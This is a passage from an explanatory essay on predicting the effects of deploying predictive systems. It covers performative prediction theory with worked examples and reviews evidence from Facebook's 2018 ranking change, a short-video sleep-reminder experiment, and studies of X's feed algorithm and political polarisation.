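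We still can't tell whether the successor does more harm overall, because 30 million of its 40 million uses are new and we don't know what people would have done instead. Uncaught errors occur in 1.2% of uses (2% × 60%), or 360,000 of the new ones. Suppose people would otherwise have done these tasks themselves and made an uncaught mistake 3% of the time. They would have made 900,000 uncaught mistakes, so the successor would prevent 540,000. It would add 20,000 among the 10 million old uses, where the rate of uncaught errors rises from 1% to 1.2%. Overall, there would be 520,000 fewer uncaught mistakes.

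Suppose instead that these people would have asked a competent colleague and gone wrong only 0.5% of the time. They would then have made 150,000 mistakes without the successor, so it causes a net increase of 230,000. The two assistants do equally well if the mistake rate without the successor is about 1.27%, but nobody could find the actual rate by studying the assistant. The comparison is also valid only if all mistakes are equally bad and people check new uses as carefully as old ones. People might never have attempted some of the tasks without the successor, in which case they would have made no mistakes on them but gained nothing either.

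Institutions without a predictive model usually have another way of deciding. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative, such as giving priority to certain categories of applicant. A court without a risk score relies on the judge's discretion. These alternatives can also be biased or inaccurate, so a model with known faults may still improve on them.

### Producers, competitors and other users

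A system can also affect people who never use it. Coding assistants appear to have cost Tailwind Labs most of its revenue, and ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow. Producers affected this way might charge for access, block AI companies or stop publishing, and each choice would leave different material for users and later models.

The people a model judges may also respond to it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will soon return after discharge. A patient who knows that high-risk people get extra care might exaggerate their symptoms. Organisations that use competing models also react to one another. The paper cites research on universities with separate admissions models and on financial institutions that predict the same market. A small change by one organisation can greatly change the data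 for the others, and the whole system may become unstable. A company that had a complete table of its own model's outputs would still have to guess what its rivals will deploy.

Users can hinder one another by following the same good advice. Suppose a journey takes 30 minutes on the main road, while the bypass takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. If 500 drivers take the bypass, the journey takes 25 minutes, so a navigation app's advice to use it is good. If 2,000 drivers follow the same advice, the journey takes 40 minutes. Researchers call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, and it complicates trials of new systems.

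The main worry with chatbots is that people will become more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which generative AI improved individuals' work but made their stories and ideas more similar. Nobody would notice this by checking replies one at a time, since each reply may improve the work it goes into. They compare this effect to algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers use the same algorithm and society may be worse off even though each of them decides more accurately. For example, a job applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's program can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if every employer uses the same program.

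Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno don't think AI advice must have this effect. The effect should be weaker if people use different models, ask in different ways or distrust what they are told. A forecaster would therefore need to know how concentrated the market is and how much people trust the advice.

### Changed behaviour as training data

People's reactions to a model can also change the model. Fybish and Susnjak describe how this might happen with software that predicts which hospital patients will die. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give others priority for a life-saving treatment, and the patient may die as a result. The death then enters the training data and appears to confirm the prediction, so the retrained model overestimates the risk for similar patients. The model that predicts returns to hospital has the opposite problem. If extra care keeps high-risk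 patients well, they look safe in the new data, and the retrained model may underestimate the risk to similar patients who don't get that care.

A familiar worry about language models is model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose information about the original human data. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are concerned about a loop that starts earlier, when people pick up a chatbot's phrases or judgements. When these people later write unaided, developers record their text as human data. Vocabulary associated with language models has already spread to academic writing and podcasts, though borrowing a word is very different from letting a model make a decision. Developers can guard against model collapse by filtering out synthetic text or commissioning new human writing, but these measures don't help if the human writers have changed too. According to Ferraz de Arruda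 and Moreno, nobody has yet studied the full loop, in which human work becomes more uniform because of AI systems and is then used to train them.

### Performative prediction

Economists worried about such loops long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so changes the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let *R*(*ŷ*) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the prediction *ŷ*, with both between 0 and 1. If *R* is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal, so at least one forecast *y*\* satisfies *R*(*y*\*) = *y*\* and comes true even though people react to it.

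Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let them come from 𝒟(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with parameters θ. They call the function 𝒟, which assigns a distribution to each possible model, the distribution map. If the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a data point *z*, the performative risk is

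PR(θ) = E<sub>*z*∼𝒟(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; θ)],

which is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces.

Because θ appears twice in this formula, a company can reduce the risk either by fitting the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the data, which they call steering. A video platform could learn what its viewers like, or it could steer them towards videos whose success is easier to predict.

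Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data while the current model θ<sub>*t*</sub> is in use and then choose

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = the value of θ that minimises E<sub>*z*∼𝒟(θ<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; θ)].

A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns it unchanged. It is then the best model for the data that it brings about, and the company has no reason to retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have the following meanings:

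- ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map. If two models' parameters differ by a distance *d*, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β times any change in the data point or in θ, so a small change can't alter the slope abruptly.
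- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. This gives it a single clear minimum, which a small change in the data can't move far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

The simplest illustration is a model that consists of a single number. A platform predicts that people will watch a video for θ minutes and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is high. As a result, the mean viewing time is 10 + εθ. With the loss (*z* − θ)², the best prediction is the mean, so each round of retraining gives

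θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = 10 + εθ<sub>*t*</sub>.

For this loss, β and γ both equal 2, and the condition for convergence becomes ε < 1.

| Round of retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.68 |
| In the long run | approaches 20 | grows without limit |

When ε = 0.5, each round of retraining halves the gap between the prediction and the stable point at 20. When ε = 1.2, any increase in the prediction raises viewing time by an even larger amount, so both keep growing. The equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ has a solution at −50, but retraining moves the prediction away from it, and viewing time can't be negative. In reality, the length of the day would limit the growth if nothing else did.

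Both columns are 10 in the first round because ε has no effect on the mean while θ is 0. Data from before the release therefore contain no information about the strength of the feedback. After a second round, the platform can calculate it from the ratio of successive changes, which is (15 − 10)/(10 − 0) = 0.5 in one case and (22 − 10)/(10 − 0) = 1.2 in the other. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a general version of this result. It requires the feedback to stay the same from one round to the next, and the platform can get the numbers only by deploying the model.

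Hardt also shows that developers can control strong feedback by penalising large predictions. With a penalty of δθ² added to the loss, each round gives (10 + εθ<sub>*t*</sub>)/(1 + δ), and retraining converges whenever ε is positive and less than 1 + δ. For ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions settle at 12.5, but people then watch for 10 + 1.2 × 12.5 = 25 minutes, twice as long as the model predicts. This error would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to know how long people will watch, but it may not matter to a platform that only wants to rank its videos, because the ranking stays correct if the feedback is equally strong for all of them.

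Even without a penalty, a stable model may not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If predicting heads with probability 0.5 + θ makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.1θ, the stable model predicts 72.2%, which is also the true probability. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts 75%, although the coin then lands heads only 72.5% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.2000 against 0.2006) because overstating the chance of heads makes the coin a little more predictable.

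Sometimes there is no stable point. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation app would do much the same if each day it sent all drivers to whichever road had been empty the day before.

### What the theory leaves out

A company would need to know ε to apply the theorem, but ε depends on the distribution map, which is normally unknown. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works on performative prediction and found that researchers had tried many proposed solutions only on theoretical models or synthetic data. They also found little work on long-term effects, such as how years of automated hiring might affect inequality. Retraining may fail to converge, or it may converge to a very poor point.

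The original theory also assumes that the distribution map never changes, so a company that deployed the same model in two different years would get the same data both times. But people who have used a chatbot for a year may ask it different things and trust it more or less than they did at first. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses an extended version in which the model and the current data together determine the future data. This is more realistic, but researchers have even more to estimate.

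Errors in the estimates can also carry over from one sample to the next. A company uses a limited sample of data to choose its next model, and that model then affects the data in the next sample. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops a method for calculating confidence regions that account for this feedback. It notes that the same feedback arises in language-model systems that keep training on data they have influenced.

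The framework of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover the case in which nobody deploys a model, which is its most serious omission for an outcome forecast. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out this gap and concludes that the framework can't define the effect of deploying a model rather than none. The framework compares a model with other models, but an outcome forecast also needs E[*Y* without *M*].

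Performative risk also measures prediction error rather than human welfare. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges high interest, which makes default more likely. If the borrower defaults, the prediction was accurate, but the borrower may be ruined. Fybish and Susnjak note that a hurricane forecast can save many lives without changing the hurricane. A prediction can therefore greatly affect society with almost no performative effect.

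### Are totals easier to predict than individual cases?

There is a good argument against this pessimism. An insurer can't tell which of its customers will have an accident, but it can predict fairly well how many will. Suppose a million drivers each have a 5% chance of an accident in a year, independently of one another. The expected total is 50,000, and the standard deviation is

√(1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 218,

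so the total will usually be within 1% of the forecast. The same calculation works for the first assistant in the invented example. If each of its 10 million uses has a 1% chance of ending in an uncaught error, random variation typically moves the total of 100,000 by only about 315. Someone could forecast next month's total from last month's without reading a single answer. In this sense, outcomes can be easier to predict than outputs.

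The argument is correct when conditions are stable and there are many independent cases, so it should work reasonably well for an established product whose users and their habits change slowly. But a new release can change conditions for everyone at once, and that change doesn't average out over more uses. In the invented example, chance moved the total by about a third of one per cent, while the successor multiplied it by 4.8.

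Even a small departure from independence matters. If the correlation between any two of *n* cases is ρ, the variance of the total is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ],

where *p* is the probability of an accident. With a correlation of only 0.001, perhaps because of icy roads, the insurer's standard deviation rises from 218 to about 6,900, or 14% of the total. Adding more drivers would hardly reduce that percentage. People who use the same model are in a similar position, since a wrong answer about a new tax rule may reach everyone who asks about it.

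Feedback causes a different kind of failure. In the video example, unlimited data from before the release would show that the mean was exactly 10. But after the platform deployed that prediction, the mean would become 15 or 22, depending on a number that wasn't in the old data.

Some totals can still be forecast despite feedback. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average, both overall and within many subgroups, no matter how the forecasts influence the outcomes. Unlike the argument from the 1950s, the proof doesn't require the response to be continuous. It assumes that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts don't change the characteristics they are based on. The algorithm has to publish forecasts and observe the outcomes, so it can't provide an answer before release.

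Forecasts that match outcomes on average may also be of little use. Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability that a forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 50% in every case, the event will happen half the time, so the forecasts will be perfectly calibrated, but they won't distinguish the cases in which it happens from those in which it doesn't. If the forecaster had announced 100% in every case, the event would always have happened and every forecast would have been exactly right. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes in this way while explaining none of the variation between cases, and can even have the highest performative risk of all the available options.

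An insurer predicts the total number of accidents, while an outcome forecast estimates how much a new system will change that number. Even excellent records of past totals would not tell the insurer how many accidents a new driver-assistance system will prevent. To find out, it would have to compare similar drivers with and without the system, as online platforms do when they run experiments on their users.

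## What have recommender systems done that their designers did not expect?

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user of a platform sees. Its designers know its behaviour unusually well, because they write the ranking rule and can record every item it displays. They can also compare users who get a new rule with users who keep the old one. Even so, users, publishers and politicians have responded in ways the designers did not foresee.

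Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how the ranking works on one of China's largest short-video apps. When someone opens the app, the system first narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It summarises the person's past viewing in a list of numbers called an embedding, and uses this to predict how he or she would respond to each candidate. It then combines the predictions into a score, roughly

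score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (predicted viewing time) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × P(like) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × P(share) + …,

where P stands for probability, and sends the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores to the person's phone. The predictions come from data, but the company chooses the weights *w* to suit its business goals.

Such a formula predicts how a person will respond to existing posts but not which posts people will write once the weights change, an omission that mattered a great deal at Facebook.

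### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its main page, the News Feed, would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mosseri, then head of News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018) that the aim was to connect people more and have them spend less time consuming media alone. In the original announcement, he explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show these higher up. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive watching was worse for well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

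Most of what outsiders know about the rest comes from leaked documents. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a group of news organisations obtained redacted copies. Accounts of the point weights, the internal research and the company's private motives all depend on these documents and on what reporters chose to quote from them. Hagey and Horwitz reported one such motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

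In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz used an internal note from December 2017 to reconstruct how the company chose the weights in little more than a month. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also studied experiments that had given some posts a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would post in response. The final scale for early 2018 was as follows:

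| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 in Metz's account, 30 in Hagey and Horwitz's |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or word-like units. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor for the relationship between the two people, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The scale did not distinguish quarrels from friendly conversations, so an insult of five different words from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the base value of a like.

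In an invented example, a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of writing a significant comment on it. The photo's expected score is 0.20 × 1 + 0.005 × 30 = 0.35. A post attacking a politician has a 5% chance of a like but a 3% chance of a significant comment, so it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.03 × 30 = 0.95 and ranks higher. The real system used thousands of other inputs, but a weight of 30 on comments still favours posts that make people angry enough to comment.

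Much of what Facebook expected did happen. According to a spokeswoman, the company had tested three strengths of the new scale on some of its users before the launch. Publishers lost traffic, as the company had warned they might. The data firm Comscore estimated that traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix in the first half of 2018. Hagey and Horwitz reported from internal memos that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed. But according to a November 2019 research note that Metz saw, MSI increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may be based on different measures or periods. Some of the engagement forecasts were also wrong. In India, the change reduced the number of people who used Facebook daily on Android phones, and by September 2018 the company had singled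 out 11 countries for a different mix with more video.

Facebook had not anticipated how publishers and political parties would adapt. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about animals did poorly. He cited a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative.

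In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they were trapped in negative campaigning. Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to the weight the algorithm gave reshares, since misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In the surveys before the launch, many users had put a low value on having their posts reshared, which was an early hint of the problem.

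### How much did the 2018 change cause?

Peretti and the parties had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would rather say it had to. The November study is better evidence that outrage was rewarded, but it covers only one month and can't show that outrage was rewarded less before 2018.

In an analysis for The Washington Post, carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski, whose company analyses social media, compared Polish parties' public posts before and after the change. He found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the claim about incentives, but what the parties wrote fits the complaints less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections and well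 before the new ranking. Law and Justice, then in government, became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the hostile campaigning took place elsewhere.

The effects of Facebook's 2018 ranking change are also hard to isolate in other countries. Constella Intelligence, a security firm, found that the proportion of insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. The ranking change came during that period, but the clashes alone could have caused the rise. In the United States, a study found that posts by local Republican parties got about twice as many shares as those by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. Kevin Reuning, who co-wrote the study, cautioned in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change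 in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that nobody could establish the cause without the algorithm itself.

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and retrieved 193 million posts from a sample of these sources, covering 2012 to 2023. They report that the political share of posts rose sharply with the 2018 change because non-political content shrank, not because political posts increased. The data cover what the sources posted, not what appeared in anyone's feed, so they could reflect how publishers responded to the change but can't measure how the ranking changed what people saw.

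Facebook's public reply was "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades and that interaction with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. A spokeswoman also argued that if Facebook were the chief cause of polarisation, polarisation would be rising wherever Facebook was popular. These are fair objections to the claim that Facebook divided whole countries, but they do not address the narrower claim by its own data scientists that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content".

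Good evidence shows that the new ranking rewarded angry posts and that some publishers and parties noticed. The evidence is weaker on how much they changed their output in response, and very weak on whether voters became more hostile. Facebook's tests before the launch could not have settled how much output would change, because a publisher has little reason to change what it produces for a small group of test users.

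Facebook knew of the problem by April 2019 at the latest, so its later actions were choices. Its staff proposed removing a boost for posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and the company did this for civic and health content in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI. The company also cut the value of the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, around October 2020, to zero. A year later, the social media chief of Poland's far-right Confederation party, which had done well with emotional posts, had noticed little difference.

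### The sleep-reminder experiment

Facebook never published a comparison with similar users, publishers and parties under the old ranking. Luo and colleagues did have a control group in their experiment, which ran on the Chinese short-video app from 29 April to 6 May 2022 as part of a campaign against unhealthy late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to go to bed.

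The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small constant *b* to the score of every reminder video for these users:

score = ordinary score + *b*.

The boost did not guarantee that a reminder would appear, and it ended for each user once one had appeared. Nothing else in the ranking changed. The system's behaviour was therefore simple to predict, and the prediction was correct. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group and found that 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder.

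The users did the opposite of what the celebrities asked. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more than the control group between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the large majority of the group who never got a reminder. To estimate the effect on those who received one because of the boost, Luo and colleagues in essence divided the average effect by the difference in exposure, 16.2 percentage points, and found a rise of about 93% in late-night use. This assumes that the assignment affected people only through the reminders. The estimate is very large for a single clip among the roughly 400 videos that the app shows a typical user each day, and Luo and colleagues themselves call their effects unusually large.

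The increase also outlasted the campaign, as these weekly averages for the treatment group show.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no significant difference |

Some people may have taken the advice. Among users who had not used the app at night in the week before the experiment, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but the difference was only marginally significant and could easily be due to chance.

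### Why would a reminder to sleep keep people watching?

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign gave the recommender new information about its users. If the system underestimates how much someone likes videos of celebrities, it will seldom show them any, so it collects little evidence that its estimate is wrong. In ordinary use, it may never collect enough to correct the error. The boost showed celebrity videos to people who would not otherwise have seen them. If they watched, the system could use the new data to give them a more attractive feed after the campaign had ended. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. It is a feedback loop of the kind that the theory of performative prediction describes.

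One piece of evidence for this is that the effect persisted after the clips were gone, whereas the effect of a persuasive message or a novelty should wear off. The mix of recommended videos also changed, and it stayed different for the following eight weeks. Games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the treatment group's recommendations, and books, cars and news a smaller one. In general, a category gained more if keen viewers of celebrity videos had already been seeing a lot of it before the experiment (*p* < 0.001). Live broadcasts, which are not part of the short-video ranking, gained no viewers. This counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the app.

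Another possibility is that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues divided the number of videos users played by the number the system recommended. If the clips had given people a new interest in celebrities, this ratio should have risen most for celebrity-related categories. It rose in almost all categories, and the increase had no clear connection with celebrities (*p* = 0.23). The researchers conclude that the system had become better at picking individual videos, although they can't fully rule out that people had become more willing to watch videos in general.

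Their explanation is plausible, but parts of the evidence are weaker than they suggest. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in the recommendations rose by only 0.6% of its previous level, while the share of games rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that viewers wanted celebrity videos. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so some of the new mix may be due to people watching later at night.

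Luo and colleagues also predicted that the system would learn most about users to whom it had previously recommended a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow this pattern, with the share of celebrity videos rising by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two moderate groups and hardly changing in the group that had seen the most, but none of the differences from that group is statistically significant. Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation for the increase is an inference, because the researchers could not observe the system's estimates of what each person liked.

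The control group may not have been entirely untouched either. The recommender learns from everyone's behaviour, so what it learned from treated users could have altered the feeds of the others. A video that became popular in one group might also have risen in the other. This is interference, and here it would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect too small. Luo and colleagues give four reasons to think it was limited:

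- Only a tenth of users were in the treatment group.
- The boost affected a tiny part of what those users saw.
- The platform updates its models in batches rather than continuously.
- A person's recommendations depend mainly on his or her own history.

These arguments rest on the study's design, and the researchers had no direct test for spillovers between users. They did check that the boost stayed within its intended hours. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. received almost the same number of reminders in both groups and used the app equally. This shows that the platform applied the rule correctly, but it provides little evidence about spillovers, because both groups would have shared the effects of any spillover.

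### X's feed and political attitudes

Platforms can easily measure increases in viewing, but changes in political opinion are harder to measure because they don't appear in a platform's own records. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured them with surveys, independently of X (formerly Twitter). In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

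The study contained two experiments. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, and those assigned to the chronological feed had the algorithm switched off. Among the other participants, those assigned to the ranked feed had it switched on.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the ranked and chronological feeds. Ranked posts had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 for chronological ones. News organisations supplied 11% of ranked posts and 27% of chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts differed by only one percentage point.

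People who switched the algorithm on moved towards conservative positions on particular issues. They did not become more partisan or more hostile to the other side, although a forecaster might have expected that from these figures alone. Of those who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among those who switched (40.9% compared with 33.4%). They also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime. An index of all these attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but statistically clear shift (*p* = 0.004).

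Switching the algorithm off did not move attitudes in the other direction; the index changed by 0.02 standard deviations (*p* = 0.45). Lack of data does not explain this, because the group that could switch it off was about three times as large as the group that could switch it on.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation based on the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so users continue to see them after turning the algorithm off. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of users who had switched would now contain a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of those who had never switched. People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably chosen their accounts under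 its influence, and turning it off left those choices in place.

The two groups may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Someone who chooses a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics, but they concede that personality could play a part. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing their views, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

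It is unclear whether anyone at X expected such effects. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results may depend on the owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had bought the company the year before. They also cite earlier work showing that Twitter's first ranked feed, in 2016, favoured right-wing content under different owners. A ranking rule could favour such content without political intent if conservative posts drew more engagement.

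### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Before the X study, the best evidence on ranked feeds came from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* summarises three experiments, each lasting three months. The experiments greatly changed what people saw and how much they engaged with the platforms, but did not notably change their attitudes. In one, which Guess and colleagues published in 2023, a chronological feed replaced the ranked one.

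The X experiment suggests that many people read too much into this result when they took it as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who were used to it, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that. Neither result rules out an effect from the first exposure. It is still an open question whether switching on Facebook's ranking would have moved opinions as it did on X, which is a more political platform.

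Researchers also dispute how typical Facebook's feed was in those months. The company had taken emergency measures for the election, some of which altered the ranking. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the company began to limit political content across the platform months before the vote and disclosed this only about a week before election day. If such measures made the ranked feed milder than usual, a comparison with the chronological feed would understate the effect of Facebook's normal ranking. The comparison would still be valid for the feed people had at the time, but it would be a poor guide to other years.

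Meta could not censor the findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text, but these safeguards did not prevent changes to the algorithm during the study. Gauthier and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of research on feeds, including their own, since a platform can change its ranking in the middle of an experiment without telling anyone.

The evidence on how a chronological feed affects use is mixed. Guess and colleagues found that it reduced engagement. But in an internal Facebook test that Cameron and colleagues describe, people with a chronological feed looked at more posts, and advertising revenue rose. The employee who reported the test guessed that users were scrolling in frustration past posts they did not want.

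### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching from one feed to another changes thousands of posts at once, so opposite effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2025. The researchers measured affective polarisation, which means dislike of people who support the other party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

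The researchers' browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed on X and sent it to a language model. The model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. For the treatment group, the extension moved these posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in the other. The preprint covers 1,256 people in summer 2024, who saw their normal feed for three days before a week of treatment.

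People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States. The comparison helps readers picture a small effect, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The final survey came a day after the experiment, and by then the changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had disappeared.

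The table puts the feed experiments side by side.

| Change to the feed | Length | Views on political issues | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: ranked to chronological, 2020 | 3 months | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X: ranked to chronological, 2023 | 7 weeks | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| X: chronological to ranked, 2023 | 7 weeks | More conservative | No detectable change |
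| X: fewer hostile posts, 2024 | 1 week | Not a main outcome | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X: more hostile posts, 2024 | 1 week | Not a main outcome | 2.5 degrees colder |

The last two rows are consistent with the others. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts that the treatment group would have seen, a far more precise change than a switch to chronological order. They also included only people whose feeds contained a minimum amount of political content, and ran the study in the months before a presidential election. They showed that a ranking can affect hostility between parties, while the results of Gauthier and colleagues suggest that X's actual ranking had no measurable effect on it in 2023, compared with no ranking.

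Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect of hostile content on how long people used X or how often they reposted, though their estimates all leaned towards slightly more reposts and likes when people saw more of it. This suggests that a company could make its feed less hostile without losing much engagement, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might care about a difference too small for this study to detect.

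### Were the fears about filter bubbles correct?

The most familiar prediction of harm from recommender systems is that they will create filter bubbles, in which people click on what they agree with, the system shows them more of it, and they become isolated from other views and increasingly hostile to those who hold them. This seems to follow from how the ranking works. The prediction combines a behaviour forecast, that the feed will become one-sided, with an outcome forecast, that a one-sided feed will polarise people.

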